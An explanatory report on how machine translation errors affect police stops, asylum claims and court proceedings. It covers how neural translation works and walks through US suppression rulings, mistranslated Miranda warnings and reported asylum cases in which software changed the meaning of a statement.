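# Machine translation errors in police, asylum and courtroom encounters

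## The three settings and how translation software works

Machine translation is the translation of text or speech by software, with no human involved. The term covers dedicated translation engines such as Google Translate and DeepL, as well as general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini when they are used to translate. *Machine Translation* (Spulak, 2025), a guide for American state courts, defines it the same way. Police officers, immigration officials and court staff use these tools with people whose language they do not speak. In an early 2024 survey of 2,520 British professionals in healthcare, social care, emergency services, legal services and the police, a third had used machine translation at work (Vieira, *Critical Language Barriers*).

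A translator works on written text and has time to reread and correct it, while an interpreter works on speech as it happens and has to deliver each answer before the next question comes. A translation app does both jobs. An officer may type a question, play it aloud in the other language and read the reply, all within a minute. The source language is the one being translated from, and the target language is the one being translated into.

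Many legal systems must provide language help in these settings. The European Convention on Human Rights entitles an accused person to a free interpreter in court, as the College of Policing reminds British officers in *Using language services* (2020). American state courts that receive federal money may not discriminate against people with limited English.

Police, asylum and courtroom encounters differ in what must be communicated, who acts on it, and whether a record survives. Records matter because the people in a machine-translated conversation can seldom check both sides of it, so a mistake that nobody noticed at the time may come to light only if a record of the original words survives.

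### Police stops and interviews

At a roadside stop, the officer has to explain the stop, ask some questions and, often, request permission to search a car or a bag. The request is the delicate part because the driver has to understand that they can refuse. An arrested suspect who faces questioning must also hear the rights warning (the Miranda warning in the United States, the caution in England), which covers several legal ideas in a few sentences. The suspect relies on the translation to decide whether to talk, and the officer relies on it to understand the answers, which may supply the grounds for a search or an arrest. Months later, a prosecutor and a judge may have to rely on the officer's account of those answers.

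Formal police interviews are well documented, at least in England and Wales. Police there must make an audio recording of interviews with suspects, according to the Law Society's *Police interviews involving sign language interpreters* (2019). When police keep a written record, *PACE Code C* (2023), the code of practice on detention and questioning, requires the interpreter to note each question and answer at the time, in the suspect's own language, and certify the note as accurate. The code also lets the suspect read the record, or hear it read, and then sign it or point out what is wrong. For a statement under caution, the interpreter writes down the suspect's words in the language of the statement, and the suspect signs that version. The official English translation follows later, so the signed original is still available if the translation turns out to be wrong. A court may also call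 the interpreter to give evidence about the interview note, which it cannot do with a translation app.

A roadside conversation translated on a phone has none of this by default. A running body-worn camera will pick up the voices and whatever the app speaks aloud, but it may miss the text on the screen. The app may keep a history, though quite possibly on a phone the police don't own. In Vieira's survey, 58% of machine translation users had used personal devices and 77% had used openly available browser tools. The survey covered five sectors, so these figures are only a loose guide to police use. Still, an employer is unlikely to have a log of a conversation translated on an employee's private phone.

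### Asylum claims

An asylum claim usually involves a written application, an interview and, after a refusal, perhaps an appeal. The same account is used throughout, and it has to cover who the applicant is, what happened, who did it, when and where, and why going home would be dangerous. Officials compare the versions. If a date differs between the form and the interview, or a brother is later called a cousin, this can affect the credibility finding, which is the decision-maker's judgement of whether the applicant is telling the truth. A translation error that would be harmless in a single conversation can therefore do damage when it conflicts with a correct version. The case officer relies on the translation, and the appeal body then relies on the officer's file.

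A written translation can be checked against the original only if someone kept the original. An applicant who types answers in Tigrinya into an app and copies the English onto the form has submitted only the English.

European Union rules on recording asylum interviews have become stricter. Under the earlier directive's article on *Report and recording of personal interviews*, states had to produce a thorough written report or a transcript, and could choose whether to record the sound. Applicants had the right to comment on mistranslations in the report, but those who could not read its language needed another translation to find them. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1348* (2024) repealed that directive and made audio recording compulsory. According to the *Practical Guide on the Audio Recording of Personal Interviews* (2025) from the EUAA, the EU's asylum agency, applicants cannot opt out, and the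 interview should not go ahead if the equipment fails. The recording is meant to settle doubts about what the applicant said, what the official asked and how the interpreter translated them, and appeal bodies can also use it.

The duty covers interviews on a claim's admissibility and merits, but not registration and screening interviews. In these early encounters, an official without an interpreter seems most likely to translate with a phone, and the applicant's answers can later be used as their "earlier account". Practice outside the EU varies. In Switzerland, the organisation Asylex was still urging the authorities to record asylum interviews when the EUAA (2024) compiled a factsheet on the subject.

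### Courts

At a court's public counter, a clerk explains which form to file, what it costs and when to come back. The court also sends out notices and orders, and receives letters, certificates and text messages as evidence. In the hearing, the judge, lawyers and witnesses have to follow one another in real time, and the person whose case it is has to follow them too.

The judge relies on translation for testimony and exhibits, while the litigant relies on it for everything else. A mistake outside the courtroom can settle a case before any judge hears it. Spulak gives the example of a person who misses a hearing because the date was mistranslated, and then faces arrest or loses by default.

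Documents are the easiest to check afterwards, because the file can hold both the source and the translation. Hearings usually leave a transcript or a sound recording, but American transcripts commonly include only the English, so they contain the interpreter's words and not the witness's. A conversation at the counter is not recorded unless the court has installed a system that stores it. Even a perfect recording is useful for finding errors only if someone who knows both languages has a reason to listen to it.

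### How the software produces a translation

Modern translation engines are neural networks, very large mathematical functions whose internal settings come from training on examples. One design, the transformer, has dominated since 2017, according to the survey *Neural Machine Translation and Multilingual NLP* (2026). In its usual form for translation, it has an encoder and a decoder, which work together to translate a sentence such as "The police charged him with battery."

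1. The software cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a list of numbers.
2. The encoder adjusts each list in the light of the others. "Charged" and "battery" could both belong to electricity, but the presence of "police" pulls them towards criminal law.
3. The decoder builds the target sentence one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source sentence and the words already written, and the software picks a likely one.
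4. The process stops when the software selects a marker for the end of the sentence.

In symbols, if *x* is the source sentence and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens of the translation, the engine scores the whole translation as

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁, *x*).

Developers train translation software on many sentences that people have already translated. Training adjusts the software's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the human translator's next word. The formula used for these adjustments has no term for whether the result is true or what the speaker meant.

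A general language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Gemini, also predicts the next token, but its basic training task is to continue text from a huge, mixed collection. Balashov (2025), in *Translation in the Wild*, points out that such models compete with dedicated engines in many language pairs even though translation is not a goal of their training. The user gives the model the source text and an instruction to translate it, and can add earlier parts of the conversation, a glossary, or a note that this is a police interview. The extra context helps with words whose meaning depends on something said earlier. An engine that works one sentence at a time cannot use a name from two sentences earlier to work out whom "they" refers to.

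Neither kind of system is better in every language. In one comparison in the *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference of the European Association for Machine Translation*, both kinds had similar past translations to work from. Google's Gemini Pro did better than the dedicated engine in 6 of 14 languages, but the dedicated engine did better overall.

Speech translation usually combines several programs: speech recognition turns the sound into text, a translation engine translates the text, and often a synthetic voice reads out the result. Each program works from the previous one's output, so the translation engine processes a misheard word like any other. Spulak lists soft or accented speech and the lack of spoken punctuation among the causes of trouble. Some apps, such as Google's live speech translation, which Slator's *Google Translate Gets Major Gemini Boost* dates to August 2025, speak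 the translation and also show text on the screen. This gives a speaker who can read a chance to catch a misheard word, but not a mistranslated one.

### Why output can be fluent and wrong

Adequacy is whether a translation keeps the meaning. Suppose an asylum applicant says in Spanish that she stayed with her sister for two days. "Two day I stay in house of my sister" is adequate because it keeps every fact, despite the broken English. Fluency is whether the translation reads naturally. "I stayed with my sister for two weeks" is fluent but gets the length of the stay wrong. A critical error is one that could change a legal right, a decision or a person's safety. For example, an officer says "You do not have to answer", and the suspect hears "You have to answer" in fluent Vietnamese.

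Software that predicts probable text achieves fluency comparatively easily, because probable sentences are mostly well formed. Adequacy depends on the output's connection to the source. When a rare legal term or unfamiliar place name weakens that connection, the engine will normally still produce a plausible sentence instead of leaving a gap. In extreme cases, known as hallucination, the output has no basis in the source at all. The encyclopedia entry *Machine Translation* (2026) lists hallucination among the risks of neural methods.

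Sometimes the source text lacks information that the target language requires. Turkish and Hungarian use the same third-person pronoun for men and women, while English usually requires "he" or "she". Spulak notes that software may choose the pronoun by stereotype, making a doctor "he" and a nurse "she". In a witness's account of an assault, such a guess could change the attacker's sex.

The person reading the output has little basis for judging its accuracy. Clumsy English at least prompts an official to ask again, but fluent English may not. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which fluent output made translations seem more reliable than they were, and argues that the confident tone of language models makes this worse.

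Translation software performs worse in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or recorded speech to train it on. With fewer examples, the engine estimates probabilities less accurately, especially for legal vocabulary, which is already scarce in everyday text. Spulak cites tests in which chatbots working in less common languages invented words or borrowed them from other languages. Developers can partly compensate for the lack of data. IEEE's *Neural machine translation* explains that one engine can share its settings across many language pairs, so that pairs with more data help those with less, and that developers can generate artificial sentence pairs for training. The problem persists despite these remedies, and in the 2026 conference proceedings Qian and Scherrer were still investigating why large language models fail in low-resource translation. It probably affects asylum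 offices most, since many applicants speak languages with far less data than Spanish or French.

### New models behind a familiar app

On 12 December 2025, Google began using its Gemini models to translate text in Google Translate (Yao, 2025, *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*). The change started in the United States and India, for translation between English and nearly 20 languages, including Spanish, Hindi and Chinese. Google also introduced a test version of live speech-to-speech translation through headphones, in more than 70 languages.

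Evidence from 2017 to 2023 therefore concerns older systems, even where the app has kept its name. Error rates from those years are a poor guide to the current app in languages that have switched engines, but may be a better guide in languages that still use the older one. Google bases its claim of leading quality on WMT25, the 2025 round of an annual competition between translation systems. Yao illustrates the improvement with the idiom "stealing my thunder". Better handling of idioms helps in conversation, but it does not show how well the app translates a rights warning. Older studies of how officers use an app, or of whether people notice its mistakes, depend less on the engine, so they remain more relevant than the older error rates.

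The change also makes old errors harder to reconstruct. A lawyer who types a question from a 2019 traffic stop into the app today will get the current translation. To know what the driver read, the lawyer needs a copy of the screen from the stop.

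## Court rulings on police who relied on translation apps

When American police find drugs in a search that a driver says was unlawful, the driver can ask a judge to suppress the evidence, meaning keep it out of the trial. The hearing on that request is one of the few occasions when anyone examines a machine-translated roadside conversation line by line. The officer testifies under oath, interpreters may review the recording, and the judge writes down what each side said and understood.

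Most of the hearings described here concern consent. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires a warrant for a search, but an officer may search without one if the person freely agrees. The prosecution has to prove that agreement. Police do not have to tell people that they may refuse, although judges can consider whether they did. When a driver says yes to a question translated by an app, the judge has to work out what the driver agreed to.

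### "¿Puedo buscar el auto?"

The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas discussed the problem most fully in *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018). At about three in the morning on 21 September 2017, Ryan Wolting, a Kansas Highway Patrol trooper, stopped a car with a suspended registration on Interstate 70. The driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, asked whether Wolting spoke Spanish. Wolting did not, so he took Cruz-Zamora to the patrol car and typed questions in English into Google Translate on his laptop. Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen, sometimes aloud, and answered in Spanish or in a little English.

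The translation app worked for simple questions. Wolting learned that the driver, Cruz-Zamora, was going to see an uncle in Kansas City and that the car belonged to a girlfriend. He issued a warning for the registration, said "Adios", and then called Cruz-Zamora back for more questions. Cruz-Zamora mentioned having $7,700 in cash in the car. Wolting then typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", and pointed two fingers at his own eyes and then at the car. According to Wolting, Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah, yeah go" and told him not to steal the money. Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

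Google Translate rendered "Can I search the car" as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" The verb *buscar* means to look for, so the Spanish means roughly "Can I look for the car?" Translating it back into English, a check known as back-translation, produced "Can I find the car." Two professional interpreters testified. Sara Gardner called the Spanish literally correct but said it was not the question Wolting had meant to ask. Johana Garcia said a Spanish speaker would not ask to search a car that way, so the driver would have had to guess.

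Even the Spanish question is a reconstruction, because nobody kept a record of what Wolting typed or what appeared on the screen. The patrol car's camera recorded only the voices and the sound of typing, so the judge had a transcript of Cruz-Zamora's answers without the questions that prompted them. Just before the apparent consent, Cruz-Zamora said something about the front of the car and about going to look for something, then "¿Cómo?", which can mean "How?" or "What do you mean?" Wolting asked whether he understood, and he said no. After more typing, he answered, "Ah, okay. Yeah...yeah. Go. Yes."

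Gardner counted nine times during the stop that the driver said he did not understand. At another point the driver seemed to read back a question about his licence as "Do you have a driver for the license?" His remark about the money suggests he knew the trooper was about to go into the car, but it doesn't show that he knew he could say no. The judge could not tell whether he had agreed to a request or obeyed what he took for an order. Consent had to be "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given", and the prosecution had not proved that it was.

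Prosecutors argued that even if the search was unlawful, the evidence should be admitted under the good-faith exception. This exception lets a judge admit evidence if the officer reasonably relied on someone else's mistake, since excluding it would do little to deter police misconduct. The federal appeals court that covers Kansas had not extended the exception to an officer's own factual mistakes, but prosecutors said Google had made this one. They added that an officer who speaks no Spanish could not check a human interpreter's work either.

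That second point has some force, but the judge rejected the argument because he thought it was unreasonable to rely on the app. He wrote that an officer might reasonably use it to ask for a name or a destination, but not to get consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially when better options were available. Wolting had conceded that a live interpreter would be more reliable. He had also testified that he did not know one was available to him, but this evidently did not persuade the judge, who suppressed the drugs as evidence.

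Part of the judge's reasoning is now outdated. He accepted the interpreters' evidence that Google Translate works word for word and cannot take context into account. Neural engines do use context, so the word "car" should have led to a better verb for "search". It seems that it didn't, and the judge's ruling needed only that poor translation, not an explanation of how the software worked. A later court considering a better translation could not simply rely on his description of the software.

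### The same verb in Texas

The prosecutors in Kansas had relied on *United States v. Salas Antuna*, decided by a federal trial court in southern Texas the year before. *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way* (Grosdidier, 2019), an article in the Texas Bar Journal, describes how a trooper stopped a visibly anxious driver with limited English and twice asked him about "drogas". The trooper then asked in English whether he could look or search, pointing to his eyes and to the trunk, and the driver opened it. The trooper also asked "¿Puedo buscar?", a phrase he had looked up in Google Translate. The Texas judge accepted that the Spanish was legally imprecise but found that it made the request clear enough, and that the trooper had in any case acted in good faith.

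The Kansas court distinguished the Texas case because the driver there had opened the trunk in response to a question in English. Nobody had asked Cruz-Zamora in English, and he had done nothing comparable. The Texas judge also had not heard interpreters criticize the software in detail.

The wording may also have mattered. "¿Puedo buscar?" has no object, so from an officer pointing at a trunk it can pass for "May I look?" Adding *el auto* turns the question into "May I look for the car?" An officer who speaks only English would think the longer question is clearer, but it is more misleading.

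### Asking to "see" the luggage

Bad translation was only part of the problem in *Commonwealth v. Carmenates* (2021), decided by the Pennsylvania Superior Court. Jeremy Hoy, a state trooper, stopped Vismani Canales Carmenates on Interstate 80 in December 2018 for following a truck too closely. When Hoy was told that the driver spoke only Spanish, he replied that they "could make it work". They passed Hoy's phone back and forth, speaking into Google Translate. If either paused mid-sentence, the app stopped recording and began to translate.

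The patrol car's video shows Carmenates giving long answers in Spanish, many of which the app did not translate. Others came out as short nonsense, including "you already see the see a bear for the girl the suitcase". There was a large toy bear in the back of the car, so the reply probably had something to do with the luggage, but nobody could have learned much more from it. Hoy testified that he had no trouble understanding the answers, though he conceded that the app was not always accurate.

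About twelve minutes into the stop, Hoy asked through the app whether he could "see" the luggage. Carmenates said "sí", opened the rear door and took out a suitcase. Hoy pointed instead to a black duffel bag, then gestured for him to open it. That bag held marijuana, and Hoy found more in the other bags, about 39 pounds in all. Carmenates testified that he had understood "see" literally, and that once the trooper began pointing he did not think he could refuse.

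The ambiguity was already in Trooper Hoy's English. He had asked for less than he wanted, so even a flawless translation would have kept the ambiguity. He also had Spanish consent forms in his car but never offered one. The full court gave this great weight because Hoy knew the app made mistakes and had a more reliable text available.

Fifteen months earlier, in *Commonwealth v. Carmenates* (2020), a three-judge panel of the same court had upheld the search on almost the same facts. The panel saw a calm, polite encounter in which the app had worked well enough and gestures had filled the gaps. Hoy pointed, and Carmenates understood and opened the bag. The full court took the pointing as evidence that the conversation had broken down. Both readings are possible, but opening a bag when a police officer points at it is much better evidence that a person understood the gesture than that he thought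 he had a choice.

The panel's legal analysis also misstated a fact that bears on that choice. It said Hoy had returned the driver's documents before asking about the luggage, which would have made it easier to drive away. Earlier in the same opinion, the panel had said he asked first, and the full court also found that Hoy still held the licence, registration and insurance card when he asked. The court withdrew the panel's decision in November 2020, and the full court's ruling kept the marijuana out of evidence.

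### A question that became a statement

In *United States v. Ramirez-Mendoza* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania accepted the driver's argument about translation but denied her motion. Mark Conrad, a state police corporal, had stopped Brenda Ramirez-Mendoza for speeding on Interstate 80 in February 2020. He spoke English into his phone, and a translation app spoke the Spanish aloud and showed it on the screen.

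They communicated reasonably well, with some lapses. The app called her boyfriend, a truck driver, "a trailer". When she was asked whether she would drive back to California with him, her answer came through as "Because the one in New York goes Kentucky from fifth and leaves Texas." When Conrad asked whether police had stopped her since she left California, his question was translated into Spanish as whether she would "go by" the police. He had no way to notice errors in the Spanish, as he could with the odd English he received.

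Then Conrad said through the app that he "would like to search the car to make sure, okay?" She nodded and said "uh-huh", and Conrad searched the car and found a large package of fentanyl. An FBI linguist later translated the app's Spanish back into English as "I like to search the car to make sure that it is all right." The app had turned "okay?", the only part of Conrad's sentence that was a question, into part of a statement.

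The judge held that she had not consented. He wrote that the app was "a useful tool with an alarming capacity for miscommunication and error", and that its general usefulness did not prove it had worked when Conrad asked for her consent. A statement that an officer likes to search cars is also more coercive than a request to search one. Conrad had not looked for a consent form or an interpreter, or checked whether she understood.

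He had also left a trained drug dog sitting in his patrol car.

The judge's finding about one Spanish word depended on the evidence the parties presented. The app had apparently used *registrar* for "to search". Because the prosecution did not call the FBI linguist to testify, the judge would not rely on the translated part of the transcript and said he had no basis for finding that *registrar* meant "to search". In fact, it is an ordinary Spanish verb for searching a car, a house or a person, and a better choice here than *buscar*. The app probably chose the right verb but made a grammatical error in the request.

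The fentanyl could still be used as evidence because, under the automobile exception, police can search a car without consent if they have probable cause, meaning facts that make it reasonably likely that they will find evidence of a crime. Conrad had noticed a strong smell of air freshener, a single key in the ignition and two phones. The car was registered to someone else, and the driver was crossing the country quickly from California to New York. She had also shown Conrad a Mexican driving licence with another woman's picture on it, and the judge doubted that the other facts would have been enough without this.

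The app contributed to those grounds. Conrad had first heard her say New York, then learned through the app that she came from California. A machine translation too unreliable to establish consent could still help an officer justify a search without consent.

### When nobody can produce the Spanish

The prosecution must prove consent, so a missing record of the app conversation ought to hurt its case, as it did in Kansas. In *United States v. Mendez-Bernal*, a 2020 Georgia case that the Middle District court summarised, prosecutors had a certified translation of the conversation that showed the driver agreeing, and the judge upheld the search.

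The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky and three other states, reached a different result in *United States v. Ceja-Torres* (2025), an opinion it marked as not recommended for publication. Ethan Whitlock, a Kentucky trooper, typed questions into Google Translate and showed the Spanish to Javier Ceja-Torres, who answered aloud in English. Ceja-Torres nodded when asked for permission to search. Whitlock testified that the conversation went smoothly and that, in his experience, Spanish speakers who did not understand the app were obviously confused. The trial judge believed him, and the appeals court found no clear error in that decision.

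Ceja-Torres had offered screenshots in which Google Translate turned "search" into the Spanish for "register". The judges called this hypothetical because there was no evidence of a mistranslation at the stop. They added that he would surely have looked puzzled if the trooper had asked to register his vehicle. If the word in the screenshots was *registrar*, as seems likely, the example did not show an error, because the verb can mean either "search" or "register".

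The reasoning is still troubling, because Whitlock could recognise confusion only if the driver showed it, and a driver who reads a fluent but wrong question may just answer it. A defendant who has no copy of the screen can do little except speculate about what was on it, and the court then rejects the argument as speculation. The record in the Kansas case had the same gap, but it also included a recording in which the driver repeatedly said that he did not understand.

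The rulings differ partly because each appeals court deferred to the trial judge's findings of fact. The Sixth Circuit was reviewing a judge who had believed the trooper, while Pennsylvania's full court was reviewing one who had found a substantial language barrier. The rulings therefore don't show that the courts disagreed about whether Google Translate is good enough.

### Mistranslated rights warnings

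Before questioning suspects in custody, police must give the Miranda warning, telling them that they may stay silent, that anything they say may be used against them in court, and that they may have a lawyer present, free if they cannot afford one. Suspects can waive these rights, but the waiver must be voluntary, knowing and intelligent. Prosecutors normally have to prove this on the balance of probabilities, but in Massachusetts they must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. According to Justia's summary of *Commonwealth v. Delossantos*, a case about warnings in Spanish, the state's highest court vacated a conviction because prosecutors had not met that standard.

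Police don't have to use a set form of words to tell suspects their rights, in English or in translation. Judges ask whether the version the suspect heard "reasonably conveyed" those rights. The leading examples involve bad translations by people rather than apps.

In *United States v. Botello-Rosales* (2013), a detective giving the Miranda warning in Spanish told a suspect that if he had no money, a lawyer who was *libre* "could be given" to him. *Libre* means available or at liberty, while the word for free of charge is *gratis*. The government has an absolute duty to provide a lawyer to a suspect who can't pay for one, so the Ninth Circuit found the warning misleading and threw out his statements.

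Officers had earlier given the same man a correct warning in English. This did not make up for the faulty Spanish warning, because nobody had told him which version was right, and a suspect does not have to work out the law from two conflicting accounts. The trial judge had found that he probably understood his rights, but the prosecution conceded that this was irrelevant.

In the Massachusetts case *Commonwealth v. Vasquez*, police investigating a fatal shooting in January 2015 asked a Spanish-speaking officer with no training as an interpreter to translate the warning for Pedro Vasquez, the victim's boyfriend. *Poor translation leads to suppressed evidence* (Olson, 2019) gives the officer's version in English. One line reads "Anything that you say can be against you ... the, of the court", and another begins "If you decide to be now, without the presence of a lawyer". Vasquez then initialled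 each warning on a form in English, which he barely knew. Prosecutors argued that he had understood the warnings anyway. The state's highest court said that a translation need not be word for word but may not be contradictory or equivocal.

The garbled warning also led the court to suppress evidence from outside the interview. According to Midpage's summary of *Commonwealth v. Vasquez*, Vasquez let police search his phone after the warning and gave them the passcode, and the court suppressed what they found. Police had also used his phone number, which they got from him after the warning, in their application for 32 days of location data. Without the number, the application no longer justified a warrant, so the court suppressed the location data too. It did not suppress the evidence of three relatives of the victim, who had identified Vasquez from surveillance footage.

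In *People v. Nguyen* (2017), the Colorado Supreme Court also accepted an imperfectly translated warning. A Denver detective had asked a police chaplain, Father Dang, to interpret for Hung Van Nguyen, a Vietnamese-speaking suspect in a stabbing. The detective said that anything Nguyen said could be used as evidence against him, but Dang said only that it "will and may be used as evidence in court". He left out "against you" again later in the interview. The majority thought this did no harm, because a warning that statements may be used in court covers their use against the speaker. They contrasted Dang's vaguer warning with an earlier Colorado case in which an interpreter had reversed the warning by telling a suspect that nothing was being used against him.

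Three justices dissented, arguing that the majority had looked only at the opening recital and ignored the exchange that followed. A Washburn Law case comment reproduces part of that exchange. Nguyen said that the detective wanted to ask about the previous night "and I have to tell him what happened," in effect saying that he thought he was obliged to answer. The chaplain, who was interpreting, translated this as "If you want to ask what happened tonight I will tell you." The detective took this as an offer to talk and told Nguyen to sign the form. The dissent is persuasive on this point, because the best evidence that the warning had failed was in Nguyen's reply, and the chaplain's translation left it out.

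### What would happen to a warning given by app

None of the app cases above settles whether a machine-translated rights warning is valid. Cruz-Zamora's lawyer raised the lack of a Miranda warning and then largely dropped the point. In Ramirez-Mendoza's case, the judge found that no warning was necessary because a driver at an ordinary traffic stop is not in custody. Such rulings are probably hard to find partly because officers use the app at the roadside, where the law does not usually require the warning.

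In *Ajay v. State*, the Supreme Court of Nevada ruled in January 2026 on a related case that involved no translation app. A Reno detective kept questioning a recent immigrant from India in English, even though the man said his English was not good and asked to talk in Hindi. At one point the detective held up a tissue box and asked him to imagine it was an attorney. The court threw out the confession, reversed a conviction that carried 35 years to life, and said police must recognise when a suspect needs an interpreter. It did not have to decide whether a translation app would have been enough.

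Courts could easily apply the existing test to an app's translation if someone had saved the target-language text. A warning that read "You have to answer" would fail, while one that omitted "against you" might pass, at least in Colorado. Software could readily repeat the *libre* mistake, since English uses one word, "free," where Spanish needs two.

Without the translated text, the dispute is over what the suspect understood. In *State v. Hernandez-Rodriguez* (2025), the Maine Supreme Judicial Court listed the factors that federal judges consider, including whether the warning was in the suspect's own language, whether a translator helped, how carefully the officer explained the rights, and whether the suspect signed a waiver, seemed to understand or had been through the American justice system before. The court also noted that the Sixth Circuit looks at the waiver mainly from the police's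 side, and upholds it if officers had no reason to think that the suspect had misunderstood. That approach suits a conversation in imperfect English, where confusion tends to show, but it works badly with an app because an officer who cannot read the output has no reason to suspect a mistake in a fluent translation.

### The "good morning" arrest

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post. The post was a photograph of him beside a bulldozer at Beitar Ilit, the West Bank settlement where he worked, with an Arabic caption meaning "good morning". Facebook automatically translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English.

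These details come mainly from the newspaper Haaretz. Police confirmed only that they had mistakenly arrested a Palestinian on suspicion of incitement and then released him, according to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017). They would neither confirm nor deny the rest. According to the Haaretz report, which Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* quotes, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Police released the man after several hours.

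According to Gizmodo, Arabic speakers told Haaretz that the software had apparently produced a form that resembles the verb "to hurt" but is not a real Arabic word. They also said any Arabic speaker would have seen the mismatch. Facebook had announced in August that it was moving to neural translation, but nobody has shown that the new engine caused this error.

In the American cases, police and driver were talking to each other, so a blank look or an odd answer might have revealed the mistake. In this case, the translation itself made police suspicious, and the man had no chance to correct it before officers came for him. An Arabic-speaking colleague could have prevented the arrest by reading the two original words.

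### Stops that never reach a judge

The Palestinian worker was released, and his case became public through a newspaper. When American drivers go home after a botched translation, their cases are even less likely to become public. Every suppression ruling above came from a case in which police found something worth prosecuting and the defendant challenged the search. If Hoy had opened the duffel bag and found only clothes, there would have been no charge, no hearing and no transcript of the garbled translation about the bear. Cases in which defendants plead guilty without challenging the search also produce no suppression rulings.

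The rulings can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody has counted how many stops police conduct through an app. They could make errors look more or less common than they are. Lawyers have more reason to contest a stop that went badly, but a driver who misunderstood and agreed to a fruitless search may never learn that he could have refused. All the app cases involve Spanish, a language with plenty of training data, and all the stops took place before Google moved the app to Gemini in December 2025.

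The rulings contain details that no accuracy test would have captured, such as an officer's choice of the word "see" or an unused form in the patrol car. Witnesses gave these details under oath and faced cross-examination. But the judges could establish the exact mistranslation only where a recording had captured the app's spoken output, and in Kansas they had to rely on a trooper's memory of what he had typed.

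## Reported errors in asylum and immigration cases

Many asylum applicants have no documents or witnesses to prove what happened to them, so the outcome depends heavily on whether an official believes them. Wright explains in *U.S. Asylum Policy* (2025), a master's thesis on the right to an interpreter, that applicants must give a detailed, consistent and plausible account at every stage to succeed. Since 2005, American immigration judges have been able to base an adverse credibility finding on any inconsistency between an applicant's accounts, even one that is not central to the claim, and such a finding can defeat the whole case.

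In the U.S. asylum process, a mistranslation can create such an inconsistency at several stages. People who are not facing deportation apply to U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which interviews them. People who are facing deportation make their claim to an immigration judge, as do many applicants whom USCIS has turned down. Applicants must fill in the application entirely in English, even in detention, according to the ACLU of Florida's *The Government Denies People Access to Asylum Because of Language Barriers*. Since September 2023, USCIS has also required applicants to bring their own interpreters to its interviews, a rule that the ACLU (2024) petitioned the government to change. In immigration court, the government pays for the interpreter. An app, a relative and a professional interpreter may therefore each translate the same account before a judge compares the versions.

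Human interpreters have caused the same kind of damage. Wright describes *Augustin v. Sava* (1984), in which a Haitian man spoke of political persecution and the interpreter said he was fleeing a "disease". A federal appeals court ordered a new hearing, which it could do because the faulty interpretation had happened in the hearing it was reviewing. A mistake is much harder to find in a form that someone translated with an app months earlier.

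### "I" and "we"

The most widely repeated machine translation case involves a woman who fled Afghanistan and sought asylum in a US court. In her first interviews she said she had gone through a particular event alone, but her written application seemed to say that other people had been with her, and the judge rejected her claim because of the difference. Uma Mirkhail, a translator working with her in 2020, went through the documents and found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we". Mirkhail described the case to Rest of World for *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023).

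Rest of World gives the woman's language as Pashto. A month later, an unnamed translator told what sounds like the same story in PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023), but called it a recent case and said the language was Dari. Mirkhail works with Respond Crisis Translation, a network of more than 2,500 translators that campaigns against unsupervised machine translation in asylum cases. The network's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* dates the rejection of at least one Afghan claim to "the past year", which does not fit 2020 either. There may have been two cases, but it seems more likely that there was one, retold loosely. None of these accounts names the tool or reproduces the woman's original statement.

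It is also unclear who used the tool. An applicant's written statement is normally her own document, so she or someone helping her may have translated it. In a later post, *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions*, Respond Crisis Translation blames "the government's machine translation errors" for the earlier refusal of an Afghan applicant who eventually won, but does not say whether this was the same person. If an official translated the statement, the government created the inconsistency it then held against her. The judge had no obvious reason to question the English text if it came from a volunteer.

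In written Dari, a single letter separates *raftam* (I went) from *raftēm* (we went), and speakers often leave out the pronoun. The writer or the software could therefore have changed "I" to "we" by mistake, though this is a guess because the original text is not public. Either way, "we went" is grammatical English, so only someone who compared it with the interview or the original would see a problem.

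According to Respond Crisis Translation, its translators stepped in and the woman eventually won. Other writers have kept citing the refusal. *In a high-stakes environment, AI is failing asylum seekers*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites it as "one reported case" and adds no new evidence. A reader who sees the case in several articles could easily mistake it for several cases.

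### A father who became a boss

Respond Crisis Translation also reported the case of a woman who had survived domestic violence and described abuse by "mi jefe". The phrase literally means "my boss" but can mean "my father" in colloquial Spanish. The software translated it as "my boss", and she was at first refused asylum. Ariel Koren, the group's founder and a former Google Translate employee, told the Guardian about the case in September 2023, and the technology news site Futurism summarised it.

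Neither Futurism nor the group gives the judge's or officer's reasons. If she had spoken of her father elsewhere, the word "boss" would have made her seem to have changed her story. Even if she hadn't, it could have weakened her claim legally, because an asylum applicant has to show a fear of persecution based on race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. A lawyer may be able to fit a daughter's abuse by her father into the last category, while abuse by an employer may look like an ordinary crime.

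Spanish has far more training data than Pashto or Dari, so a shortage of text doesn't explain this error. The software picked the more common meaning. A current language model might have chosen the right one if the sentence had also mentioned the family home, but an applicant filling in a form may not mention it.

Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, reported in September 2023 that translators had also blamed AI tools for turning names into months. This could happen with the name Asad, which is common among Afghan men and is also a month in the Afghan calendar, beginning in late July. If software makes that mistake in a sentence about an arrest, the translation gives a date instead of naming the person. An official who compares dates would then find a conflict that the applicant could not explain, having never given the date.

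Context also reported on Carlos, a Portuguese speaker from Brazil whose asylum application was garbled. Respond Crisis Translation says he spent months in US custody without language help or proper medical care. The problem in his case was more the lack of any interpreter than a single wrong word.

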